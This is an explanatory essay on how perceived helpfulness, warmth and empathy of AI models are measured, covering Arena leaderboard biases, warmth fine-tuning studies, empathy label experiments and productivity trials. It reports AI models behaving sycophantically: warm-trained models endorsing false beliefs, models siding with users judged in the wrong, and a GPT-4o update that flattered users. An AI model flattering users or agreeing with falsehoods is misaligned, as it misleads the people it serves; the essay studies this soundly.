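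Some influences on votes have nothing to do with the reply. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from comparisons that interrupt an ordinary conversation. These votes favored the reply on the left and models from the same company as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Arena added a term to the formula to correct for each effect. These corrections are easy to defend, since a reply's position on the screen doesn't make it more helpful.

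Length is harder to correct for, because a longer reply may be better, as when it explains each step of a calculation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their method could mistake this kind of quality for style, and propose randomised trials to test this. Whether to correct at all depends on what the score is for. If an evaluator wants to know which replies people like, the uncorrected result is right, because people did like the long ones. An evaluator who wants to use votes as evidence of which replies contain better advice has a reason to correct for length.

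The effect of length also varies by setting. In August 2025, Arena found that style affected votes differently when models searched the web, and it stopped correcting its search leaderboard for style by default while it studied why. In *Beyond Cultural Knowledge*, Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues (2026) asked native Arabic speakers to rate how culturally appropriate six models' replies were and to justify every rating in writing. The correlation between length and score was −0.01. Fanar 2.0, an Arabic-centred model, had the second-highest score and by far the shortest replies, typically about 530 characters. Raters spent an average of 25 minutes on each set of six replies, so they may have relied less on first impressions than Arena voters do, but they were also judging a different quality.

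Confidence can also raise ratings. Petrova and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Hosking and colleagues, who found that people favour assertive outputs and give too little weight to factual errors when rating them. A developer could therefore raise a model's perceived helpfulness by removing warnings that an answer might be wrong, even where the warnings were justified.

### When developers choose which version to enter

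Developers can also improve a score by choosing among versions of a model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of 2 million Arena votes and found that a few companies had tested many versions privately and published only the score of the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which had entered its own models in the ranking.

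Publishing only the best of several scores biases the result upward, even if all the versions are equally good. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of the same model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly replied that the gap was ordinary statistical noise, since the confidence intervals overlapped. But noise causes the bias, because a developer who keeps the higher score keeps the luckier one. If a company entered 27 identical copies, each with a confidence interval of 21 points either side, the best would score about 21 points too high on average.

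The two sides disagree about the size of the effect. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points from testing 10 versions. Arena objected that this result depended on how much variation the simulation assumed between versions. It put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that new votes after release would reduce it to zero. In September 2025, Arena began marking the scores of models tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes come in. It also publishes the best and worst rank each model could hold, based on the confidence intervals, which makes it harder to overinterpret a lead of a few points.

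New votes remove the luck, but not the effect of choosing the version that suits Arena's voters best. That version's score may be accurate for those voters and still mislead everyone else. For example, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena then added the version that the public could download.

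Developers could also train their models on requests and votes from the site. Singh and colleagues trained models with different shares of Arena data. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made from Arena requests, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses an AI judge and 500 fixed requests, so the experiment doesn't show how much human votes would change. It does suggest that a model can get better at what one group of users asks for without improving much in general.

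### When no single ranking fits

Different crowds may have different rankings, and a single crowd may have no consistent ranking at all. Suppose a third of voters prefer X to Y to Z, a third prefer Y to Z to X, and a third prefer Z to X to Y. Then two-thirds prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X, so the majority preferences form a cycle even though each voter's ranking is consistent. The Bradley–Terry model would give all three the same strength and predict a 50% chance for every comparison, although one option wins each comparison with two-thirds of the votes.

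Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries*, give an example with two groups. The English speakers are consistent, since 80% of them prefer model 1 to model 2, 80% prefer model 2 to model 3, and 80% prefer model 1 to model 3. The Spanish speakers agree with them except on the last comparison, where 80% prefer model 3 to model 1. Pooling the two groups gives these results:

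| Comparison | 60% English speakers | 40% English speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 against model 2 | 80% prefer model 1 | 80% prefer model 1 |
| Model 2 against model 3 | 80% prefer model 2 | 80% prefer model 2 |
| Model 1 against model 3 | 56% prefer model 1 | 44% prefer model 1 |

In the second crowd, a Bradley–Terry ranking would put model 1 first and model 3 last if each pair of models were compared equally often, even though 56% of voters prefer model 3 to model 1. Model 3 would rank below model 1 because it loses so heavily to model 2.

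A maximal lottery gives each model a probability instead of a rank. The probabilities are set so that no rival is expected to win more than half of its comparisons against a model drawn at random from the lottery. In the first crowd, model 1 beats both others and gets 100%. In the second, models 1 and 3 get about 45.5% each and model 2 gets about 9%. A company could draw a model at random for each user, or it could treat the models with a positive probability as the top tier and choose among them by price.

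Lotteries also handle duplicate models better than Bradley–Terry rankings do. If a developer enters an exact copy of a model, the two split the original's probability, and the other models' probabilities stay the same. By contrast, adding a copy can change a Bradley–Terry ranking.

The example also shows a weakness, because model 1's probability of being chosen fell from 100% to less than 50% when the share of English speakers fell from 60% to 40%. Khalaf and colleagues therefore propose robust lotteries, which maximise the win rate in the group they serve worst. They divided Arena's votes into four groups by the language of the request. The ordinary maximal lottery chose only Gemini 2.5 Pro, which did noticeably worse in some languages. The robust lottery spread its probability over Gemini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4, and its worst result in any language was better than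 the ordinary lottery's.

This protects small groups, but somebody has to decide which groups to protect. Dividing the same votes by age or occupation could produce a different lottery, and the votes don't show which division is right. A company that knows which language its user writes in can often do better by looking up the favourite of that language group than by drawing from a lottery designed for everyone.

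### Helpful to whom, for what, and how

Ratings depend on the tasks as well as the raters. On Scale AI's leaderboard, versions of Claude that reasoned at length before replying did better on difficult requests than versions that didn't. But difficult requests were rare, so the overall ranking showed no clear benefit from reasoning and could mislead a programmer who asks mostly hard questions. Jung, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Who Defines "Best"?*, analysed Arena's data and likewise concluded that a single score often hides how models behave on different kinds of request. The mix of requests can also change over time. The votes that Arena began to count in May 2026 involved longer and harder requests, with more coding.

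Conditions include everything else that affects the judgement, such as the instructions given to the model and how the raters see its replies. In the Arabic study, Gemini 3.1 scored 3.84 out of 5 and Fanar 2.0 scored 3.83. Raters who gave Gemini low scores often objected to a secular or Western framing, while those who gave Fanar low scores more often objected to errors such as misquoted verses. A one-sentence instruction to answer according to Arabic cultural norms raised Gemini's score to 4.57. The trained model was the same, so a report of Gemini's score is incomplete without the instructions it was given.

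A claim about perceived helpfulness must therefore specify who found the model helpful, on which tasks, and under what conditions. If the evidence comes from votes, the claim must also name the models being compared. Stated this way, the HUMAINE result is that adults in the US and UK, weighted by age, ethnicity and politics, preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro to the other 27 models on average, in text conversations on topics they chose, when they saw both models' replies to the same messages. Someone who sees only one model's reply might not notice the difference.

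If an evaluator publishes results for each group, readers can reweight them for other populations. Suppose raters in group A prefer model X to model Y 65% of the time, and raters in group B do so 40% of the time. A firm whose clients are 20% group A and 80% group B can calculate that X would win 0.2 × 65% + 0.8 × 40% = 45% of comparisons, and choose Y. This assumes that the firm's clients have the same preferences as other members of their groups and ask for similar things. If the evaluator had published only that X won 57.5% of the votes overall, the firm would probably have chosen X.

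## Perceived warmth and empathy

A rater may prefer a reply because it is useful or because it is friendly, and a vote doesn't show which. To study friendliness separately, some researchers trained models to sound warmer and checked what else changed. Others showed people the same sympathetic messages but varied who had supposedly written them.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) defines a model's warmth as the degree to which its outputs lead users to infer positive intent. The idea comes from social psychology, where warmth is a judgement about whether others mean to help or harm.

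This definition makes warmth a response-dependent property, because it depends on what users infer about the model's intentions. The inference doesn't have to be correct, so a model with no intentions could still be warm in this sense. The definition doesn't specify the conditions under which users read the replies, such as what they believe about who wrote them.

### Scoring an impression with a program

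Ibrahim and colleagues needed warmth scores for thousands of replies, which would have cost too much to collect from people. They used a metric from Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HumT DumT*, which relies on GPT-2, a small and old language model. GPT-2 estimates how probable a text is after phrases that introduce a warm speaker (a friend, lover, mentor or idol) and after phrases that introduce a cold one (a stranger, enemy, examiner or dictator):

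warmth score = log (probability after warm phrases / probability after cold phrases)

A text scores 0 if it is equally probable after both kinds of phrase. If it is three times as probable after "The friend said" and similar phrases, it scores about 1.1, the natural logarithm of 3.

This calculation doesn't use users' impressions, so other evidence must show that the metric measures warmth. Cheng and colleagues asked four students who knew the project to label texts as warm or cold. The students' agreement was only moderate, above 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but the texts that most of them called warm scored higher on the metric on average. Ibrahim and colleagues also had people rate replies from their original and retrained models, and the raters found the retrained ones warmer.

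In both checks, people's impressions were the standard and the program had to match them, as with a colour meter.

### Five models trained to sound warmer

Ibrahim and colleagues took 3,667 ChatGPT replies from 1,617 real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite each one in a warmer style. They then fine-tuned (further trained) five existing models on the rewritten replies. The models, all now old, were GPT-4o and four smaller ones that anyone can download.

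The researchers then put the same questions to the original and warm versions of each model. GPT-4o marked the answers, and the researchers checked a sample of its marks against people's. The warm versions made more errors on all four question sets:

| Question set | What it tests | Rise in error rate |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | medical knowledge | 8.6 points |
| TruthfulQA | resistance to common falsehoods | 8.4 points |
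| MASK Disinformation | resistance to promoting conspiracy theories | 5.4 points |
| TriviaQA | general facts | 4.9 points |

After adjusting for differences between tasks and models, error rates rose by an average of 7.43 percentage points, a large increase given that the original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%. The increase was 11.9 points when the prompt included a sentence in which the user expressed sadness, and it was also larger when users stated a wrong belief. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, well above the average for plain questions.

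The University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* gives an example in which a user asked two versions of a model whether Adolf Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original version replied that he had killed himself in his Berlin bunker. The warm version invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said that many people believe he escaped.

Extra training alone doesn't seem to explain the warm versions' higher error rates. They did about as well as the originals on MMLU's general-knowledge questions and GSM8K's school mathematics, except that the smallest model lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Cold versions of three of the models, fine-tuned on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style, ranged from 3 points worse than the originals to 13 points better. The warm versions' replies were shorter, but adjusting for length reduced the average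 rise in errors only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

The training may have changed more than the style. According to the study's preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), the researchers instructed GPT-4o to preserve every factual detail and "transform only the style" when rewriting replies, but also to offer reassurance and validate the user's feelings. Telling a worried patient that things will be fine is partly a claim about the patient's health. The researchers compared 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so they could have missed some changes in content. Even if they did, the lesson for developers is much the same, because a company that wants a warm chatbot will probably want it to offer reassurance too.

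### Why changing one property changed the other

The researchers aimed to change how warm the model seemed to users, and they also changed its measured accuracy. The two properties still differ in kind, because users' impressions determine whether a model is warm but not whether its statements about Hitler are correct.

Locke's account of powers helps explain how two such different properties can change together. A fire's powers to warm a hand and to melt wax have the same basis, so building up the fire for warmth also melts a nearby candle faster. Similarly, fine-tuning a model for warmth changes its weights, and some of those weights evidently also affect which answers it gives.

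The models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to be cold changed their tone without becoming much less accurate. The researchers also instructed three of the models to be warm without retraining them. Errors often rose, but by less than with training and not as consistently. The researchers suggest that warmth and error might go together because people often soften the truth to be kind in the conversations that models learn from, and because raters may reward kindness over correctness during training. Neither reason makes the trade-off inevitable. The researchers propose training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as a skilled therapist's replies, though nobody yet knows whether that would preserve both warmth and accuracy.

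A developer who changes a chatbot's tone therefore can't assume that earlier accuracy scores still apply. Rerunning only MMLU and GSM8K would have missed most of the loss of accuracy in this experiment.

### The same words from a different author

When Ibrahim and colleagues retrained a model, both its replies and people's impressions of them changed. Experiments on source labels isolate the observer's effect by keeping the text the same and changing only who readers believe wrote it.

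Most of these experiments measure perceived empathy, which is close to warmth but harder to define. Psychologists often divide empathy into understanding what someone feels (cognitive empathy), sharing the feeling (emotional or affective empathy) and wanting to help (motivational empathy).

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. In the first, participants described a recent emotional experience and waited 60 seconds for a reply. The researchers told some of them that an AI was writing it and others that another participant was, but an AI wrote every reply. People who believed that a person had written to them rated the reply as more empathic by 0.34 standard deviations (Cohen's d). With a difference of this size, a random person from the "human" group would give a higher rating than a random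 person from the "AI" group about 60% of the time.

In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated that study as a class project with a different AI model and 272 participants. Replies labeled "human" received an average rating of 9.15 out of 10, compared with 8.46 for replies labeled "AI", an effect size of 0.47.

Because an AI wrote everything in these studies, they can't show how much the label matters compared with the words. Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025), in *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, varied both. They took 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one reply from a doctor and one from ChatGPT. Each of 1,454 participants read one question and one reply, with a true or false statement about who wrote it, and rated the reply's empathy from 1 to 5. The averages were:

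| Actual author | Readers believed a chatbot wrote it | Readers believed a doctor wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| Doctor | 2.33 | 2.58 |

Replies written by ChatGPT were rated about 1 point higher than replies written by doctors, and labeling a reply as a doctor's rather than a chatbot's raised its rating by about 0.3 points. Replies written by ChatGPT but labeled as a doctor's scored highest. ChatGPT's replies offered more validation and reassurance than the doctors' and seemed much less rushed.

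The size of the label effect is uncertain because the researchers kept only people who passed several checks, including remembering the stated author. That left 978 people who thought a doctor had written the reply and 476 who thought a chatbot had. If the groups began at about the same size, many people must have missed the chatbot label or failed another check, and those who remained may not be typical.

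*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) compared ratings from readers who were told whether a person or an AI wrote each reply with ratings from readers who weren't. In one study, the human replies came from trained volunteers at a crisis line. Readers who weren't told the source rated the AI's replies 0.83 points more compassionate on a 5-point scale. Among readers who were told, the difference was 0.38. In another study, the human replies came from people the researchers had picked for their compassionate writing, and the difference was 0.65 among readers who weren't told and 0.27 among those who were. But the participants were judging replies to somebody else's troubles, and people might react differently to replies about their own.

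The clearest apparent exception is the first of two experiments in *Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026). The 641 participants rated relationship advice, and the label had no statistically significant effect on any of four ratings. But another 288 people had failed to recall their instructions, so the label was probably easy to miss. Average ratings were also lower with the AI label than with the human label in all eight comparisons, which suggests a small effect rather than none. In the second experiment, 500 people saw the label on every page. They rated satisfaction with the advice 3.60 with the AI label and 3.91 with the human label, and emotional empathy 3.08 and 3.41. The other two ratings were also lower with the AI label, but the differences did not meet the researchers' strict standard of significance.

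Telling people that their partner is an AI can also change how they take part in a conversation. In *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) had German students exchange personal questions and answers with a partner for 15 minutes. A person or an AI had written the partner's answers in advance. Students who thought their partner was an AI felt less close to it than students who thought it was a person, and they wrote shorter answers. They still felt closer to it than before the conversation. The students' lower effort may therefore explain some of the difference in closeness.

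### Is the label a bias or a piece of evidence?

One interpretation is that empathy is a property of the text and that a label naming its source biases readers' judgement, much as an expensive label may lead a wine taster to overrate a wine. If this is right, ratings from readers who know the source are less accurate, and evaluators should hide it.

Another interpretation is that people judge empathy partly by its source. If a colleague sends you a thoughtful apology and you later learn that her assistant wrote it, you needn't think less of the wording, but you have less reason to believe that she is sorry. Similarly, learning that an AI wrote a comforting message gives readers evidence about whether anyone understood them or cared. On this view, hiding the source withholds evidence that readers need to judge empathy.

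If raters treat the label as evidence, it should matter most for judgements about feeling and caring, and several results fit this prediction. In the 2025 preprint of *Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy*, most of the label's effect came from replies that emphasised emotional sharing and care. In Zhao's replication, the label significantly lowered ratings of affective and motivational empathy, but not of cognitive empathy.

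The effect also depends on what a message is for. In *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025), participants rated a man's warmth from a message he had sent. A label saying that he had used AI lowered his average rating from 5.59 to 4.76 for a message of thanks and from 5.83 to 4.75 for an apology. It made no such difference when he was bragging or blaming someone. A general dislike of AI should have lowered all four ratings, although a man who is blaming someone may already seem too cold for the label to lower his rating much further.

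People also discount empathy from some human sources. *The illusion of empathy* (Dorigoni and Giardino, 2025) attributed messages about a birth or a terminal illness to a close friend, a florist, Google or ChatGPT. People valued the messages less when the supposed source was emotionally distant or artificial. A florist is human, so prejudice against machines can't fully explain the result. The Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that people value empathy partly for what the other person gives up to offer it. A friend chooses to spend an hour listening, but a chatbot gives up nothing by doing so.

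The best evidence for bias is that ratings of other qualities fall too. In the second experiment by Festor and colleagues, the label lowered satisfaction with the advice by 0.31 points, almost as much as the 0.33 for emotional empathy, even though the advice was the same. In the medical study, the chatbot label also lowered ratings of information quality. This is weaker evidence of bias, because patients who can't check medical claims have good reason to trust a doctor's more.

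Both interpretations are probably partly right, but the evidence interpretation better explains why ratings of feeling and care depend so much on the label. The wording of the questions also matters. Festor and colleagues measured emotional empathy by asking whether the author "seems to experience similar emotions or situations" to those of the person seeking advice. A rater who knows the author is an AI can hardly ignore that when answering. To separate the two effects, an evaluator could ask some questions about the words, such as whether the reply mentions the feeling the person described, and others about whether the writer cared. If the label lowered both sets of ratings by the same amount, bias would be the better explanation.

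What these experiments held fixed also depends on the interpretation. If readers are judging only the text, the object was the same under both labels and only the observer changed. But the label changed what readers took the object to be if they are judging the text as a message from someone. The GPT-2 metric gives the same words the same score under either label because it estimates the likely kind of speaker from the wording, whereas a reader who already knows the speaker doesn't need to guess.

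### Feeling cared for and being cared for

A reader can be wrong about whether a response comes from someone who cares. *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, a philosophical article, points out that a parent's empathy for a child has value even if the child doesn't think it is genuine. Empathy in this sense is a fact about the parent, so it isn't response-dependent, though perceived empathy is. Some researchers think this kind of empathy matters in medicine. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) reports the view that patients must sense real feelings in the person caring for them to get the medical benefits that studies have linked to empathy.

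In the studies by Rubin and colleagues, people who were falsely told that a human had written an AI's responses rated them higher than people who knew an AI had written them. Psychologists call this difference the "AI penalty", which suggests that the higher rating is the correct one. It would be just as reasonable to take the informed raters' score as the baseline and call the difference a bonus for the false human label.

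Hiding the source may not solve this problem, because readers may assume that a person wrote the text. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, AI-written advice scored 4.13 for quality with a human label, 4.08 with no label and 3.91 with an AI label. The unlabelled score was much closer to the human-labelled score, but the differences were not statistically significant, and the researchers had picked texts that sounded especially human.

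High empathy ratings don't show that people would choose an AI over a person. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a review by Ong, Goldenberg and colleagues (2026), found that people tend to prefer human empathy even when they have rated the AI's words higher or have to wait for a person.

A warmth or empathy test should therefore match how people will encounter the model. A clinic that plans to offer patients an openly labelled chatbot should look at ratings from people who knew a chatbot wrote the replies, like the 3.30 in the medical study. The 3.65 applies to a doctor sending ChatGPT's reply under her own name without the patient ever finding out.

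## Being helpful compared with being found helpful

When patients know they are reading a chatbot's replies, their ratings can show a clinic how the replies will come across, but not whether the patients will make better decisions about their health. In several recent experiments, researchers studied both what people thought of an AI model's help and how it affected them, and the two sometimes moved in opposite directions.

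### Causing approval and deserving it

In the 1980s the philosopher John McDowell proposed that values, like colours, are tied to people's responses. In *Are Moral Qualities Response‐dependent?*, Cuneo (2001) summarises his view as the claim that moral qualities are dispositions to elicit merited responses in appropriate agents.

McDowell (2006), in *Response to Dan López de Sa*, writes that values are linked to responses that are "not merely elicited but merited". Merit is where values differ from colors. A tomato is red if it is disposed to look red to people with normal eyesight in good light, and nobody asks whether it deserves to look red. But people can admire an act that isn't admirable, for example because someone lied to them about the motive for it.

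A reply from an AI model can also get a rating of 5 without deserving it, like the printer instructions that seemed helpful but didn't work. The 5 correctly records how the rater responded to the reply, but somebody has to try the instructions to find out whether the reply deserved it.

Low ratings can be undeserved too. McDowell holds that people may be unable to recognise something valuable, and that a person may fail to see the force of a good argument without being to blame. So a beginner who gives a rating of 2 to a correct explanation she can't follow has not been careless.

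In *Moral Values, Secondary Qualities, and Paint*, Millgram objects to the comparison with colour. Anyone can change a thing's colour by painting it, and flattery can change ratings in a similar way. If a developer makes a model open every reply with "What a thoughtful question!", its perceived helpfulness may really rise, although its advice is the same as before.

McDowell's distinction doesn't provide a way to measure merit. An evaluator who uses her own sense of what is helpful to decide which ratings are merited has the same problem as the laboratory that hired raters for agreeing with its staff. She needs another standard, and two obvious ones are the judgment of people who know the subject and the outcome of the user's task.

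### A rating, a verdict and an effect

For any reply, then, an evaluator could try to find out:

- the user's rating, which is how helpful the user judged the reply
- an expert's verdict on whether the reply was correct and suitable
- the effect on the task, which is how the task turned out with the reply, compared with how it would have turned out without it

An outcome measure is a score based on what happened to the user's task or state, not on anyone's opinion of the output. Examples include the time a repair took and the share of patients who chose the right kind of care. The effect of an AI's help is the difference between the outcome with it and the outcome without it, and the user sees only one of these. Someone whose printer starts working after she follows a model's advice doesn't know whether it would have started working anyway. Researchers address this by randomly assigning which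 people or tasks get the AI's help, then comparing average outcomes with and without it.

In Locke's scheme, a model's effect on a task is in the same category as the sun's power to melt wax, which doesn't depend on what anyone thinks of the sun. Such a power still depends on the thing affected. Fire softens wax but hardens clay, and the same advice may save a beginner an hour but delay an expert by ten minutes.

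The parallel is looser for advice than for sunlight, because most advice works only if a person decides to use it. Instructions for fixing a printer don't work unless the owner trusts them enough to try them. Her opinion of the instructions can therefore contribute to their effect, but it doesn't measure that effect.

### Developers who misjudged their own speed

METR's trial with experienced programmers, in which AI tools slowed people down, is the clearest case of users misjudging a tool's effect. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether they could use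 AI on each task. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, both now old models, but they were free not to use AI.

The researchers calculated

change in time = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI disallowed) − 1

and used the forecasts to adjust for how hard each task was. The result was +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%. At that rate, a task that takes 2 hours without AI takes about 2 hours 23 minutes with it. The developers had forecast a saving of 24%. When they had finished all their tasks, they still estimated that AI had saved them 20%, which would bring the 2 hours down to 1 hour 36 minutes. Outside experts did no better: economists predicted a saving of 39% and machine learning researchers 38%.

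The developers also supplied the recorded times by reporting how long they had spent on each task. But reporting the time spent on one task is much easier than estimating how much time AI saved over many, because no developer did the same task both with and without AI.

Looking at the finished work wouldn't have exposed the mistake, because other project members usually reviewed the code, and their standards were so high that the code they accepted rarely contained errors. Good code can still take too long to write, so a model can have a harmful effect on the person making a product even when reviewers judge the product favourably.

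Becker and colleagues warn against reading the slowdown as a general fact about AI. They examined 21 features of the setting that might explain it and found evidence that five contributed. The developers knew their projects unusually well, and the projects were large, averaging 1.1 million lines of code.

A follow-up by METR (2026) began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who had taken part before (interval −38% to +9%) and 4% less for the 47 new developers (−15% to +9%). So the slowdown had probably disappeared, though both intervals include zero.

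METR considers these figures unreliable because developers' preference for working with AI had begun to affect which developers and tasks entered the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants admitted holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so AI probably saved more time than estimated.

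METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids part of this problem. Participants had eight hours to make the same training script run faster and were randomly assigned to work with either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The pilot didn't require anyone to give up AI or let anyone choose their task. However, because it only compares two models, it can't show how much faster people work with either one than without AI.

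### Advice that changed no decisions

A model that gives medical advice can score well above the people who use it. In *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied how people in Germany decide whether to seek care. In March 2024, 600 people with no professional medical training each read a real patient's description of symptoms and chose between emergency care, seeing or calling a doctor, and self-care. They then saw advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, assigned at random, and chose again.

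| Source of advice | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 54.8% | 54.2% |
| Ada | 53.2% | 64.5% |

Ada alone had got 19 of the same 27 cases right, or about 70%, and its users' accuracy rose most of the way to that level. The accuracy of ChatGPT's users did not change.

*Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reports that, across the studies reviewed, language models working alone got such decisions right 57.8% to 76.0% of the time, and laypeople 47.3% to 62.4%. If ChatGPT's advice in the trial was near the top of the range for models, its readers ignored or misunderstood a lot of good advice. If it was near the bottom, they had little to gain from it. Either way, a company that advertised 76% would mislead patients about how well they would choose with the model's help.

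Before the trial, Kopka and colleagues interviewed 24 people as they used one of the two systems. Some complained about generic replies or felt overwhelmed by the amount of information. Others trusted a system more because it seemed to respond to them personally or because using it felt like a social interaction. Those impressions can raise a system's rating without making its advice more accurate.

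The trial is limited as evidence about real use because participants read a finished page of advice about someone else's symptoms and couldn't ask follow-up questions. ChatGPT has also changed a great deal since. A conversation might have cleared up some misunderstandings or given people more chances to leave out an important symptom.

### Flattery

In the developer trial, users overrated a tool that slowed them down. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them too readily, can be worse, because the quality that earns the high rating may also cause the harm. The models that researchers trained to sound warmer showed some sycophancy, making more errors when users stated a wrong belief.

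In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first measured how common sycophancy was. They took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. In every post they used, the forum had voted that the writer was in the wrong. On average, the 11 models they tested told the writer that they were not in the wrong in 51% of cases.

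They then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a quarrel of this kind and read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model over eight rounds of messages, and the researchers had set up the model to be either sycophantic or not. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7. Compared with the other reply or model, the sycophantic one changed their average answers as follows:

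| Question | Imagined quarrel | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| How far were you in the right? | +62% | +25% |
| How willing are you to repair things? | −28% | −10% |
| How good were the replies? | +9% | +9% |

People also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. They may have become less willing to repair things with the other person partly because the sycophantic model mentioned that person less often.

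A developer who chose between these two models by users' ratings would have picked the sycophantic one in both experiments. Whether that would have been a mistake depends on whether the participants should have made amends. In the imagined quarrels, the forum's vote is some evidence that they should have. For the live conversations, the researchers deliberately asked about ambiguous conflicts, so some participants may not have owed anyone an apology. The experiments also recorded only what people were willing to do just after reading or chatting, not what they later did.

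OpenAI released a model with this fault in late April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they proposed. OpenAI said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Trials with a small share of users had looked favourable. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released it anyway.

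The users' ratings conflicted with the experts' judgment, and the company followed the ratings. The update combined several changes, so it is hard to know how much of the flattery came from training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback. But the episode suggests that ratings are risky to train on as well as to measure with, because training pushes a model towards whatever raises the rating, even when the higher rating isn't deserved.

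### When the expert's verdict is the doubtful part

Asking an expert is quicker than running a trial, but a study of school lessons gives a reason to check first whether expert ratings match measured effects. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, had 16 language models rate transcripts of American mathematics lessons for pupils in their fourth and fifth years of school. The models rated seven aspects of teaching, such as how the teacher dealt with pupils' mistakes. Trained human raters had already scored videos of the same lessons. The researchers also had an estimate of how much each teacher's pupils had learned over the year compared with what their earlier results and circumstances predicted.

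To compare two sets of scores, Hardy and Kim took every possible pair of lessons and asked whether both sets put the pair in the same order. Leaving ties aside, the measure is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Ten lessons make 45 pairs. If a model's ratings put 27 pairs in the same order as the pupils' results and 18 in the opposite order, τ is (27 − 18)/45, or 0.2. A value of 0 means the model's ratings don't help predict which teachers' pupils learned more, and a negative value means the model tends to give higher ratings to the lessons of teachers whose pupils learned less.

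Models whose ratings agreed more with the human experts did not match the pupils' progress any better, and in many cases they matched it worse, with more negative values. Keeping only the ratings on which three models were unanimous often weakened the match further, because the models misjudged good teaching in the same way. Changing the model or the prompt did not solve the problem either, since those choices reliably accounted for only 15% of the variation in error.

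The pupils' progress is a rough measure. It gives one estimate per teacher for a whole year, whereas the models read only part of one lesson, from a transcript rather than the video the human raters had. Random error of this kind should mostly pull τ towards zero, so it explains a weak correlation better than a consistently negative one. Even so, a company that tested an AI teaching coach only by its agreement with expert raters could easily select a model that was worse at recognising what helps children learn.

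### What ratings have in their favour

When a user asks for comfort or for something that is a matter of taste, no expert or outcome can overrule her if she still likes the reply after thinking it over. Words that consoled her on Monday may seem glib by Friday, so an evaluator has reason to ask her again, but the evaluator still has to rely on her judgment.

Somebody also has to choose which outcome to measure. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked separately how much AI had increased the speed and the value of their work. The median answer was a factor of 3 for speed, but between 1.4 and 2 for value, depending on how the question was worded. Both answers can be correct. For example, a researcher may use AI to build an interactive display of her data in an hour instead of a week, but the display may hardly matter to her project.

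Those answers are probably too high. METR's own staff, who know about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains in value of any group. Seven respondents claimed a tenfold gain or more on at least two questions about value. METR could look at the public work of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. But someone who replaces opinions with a count must still choose what to count. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* reports a study in which developers with AI tools wrote much more code but did not release as much new software. A manager who counts releases would therefore be less impressed with the tools than one who counts code. Becker and colleagues avoided both measures in their trial, partly because AI can make code longer without making it do more.

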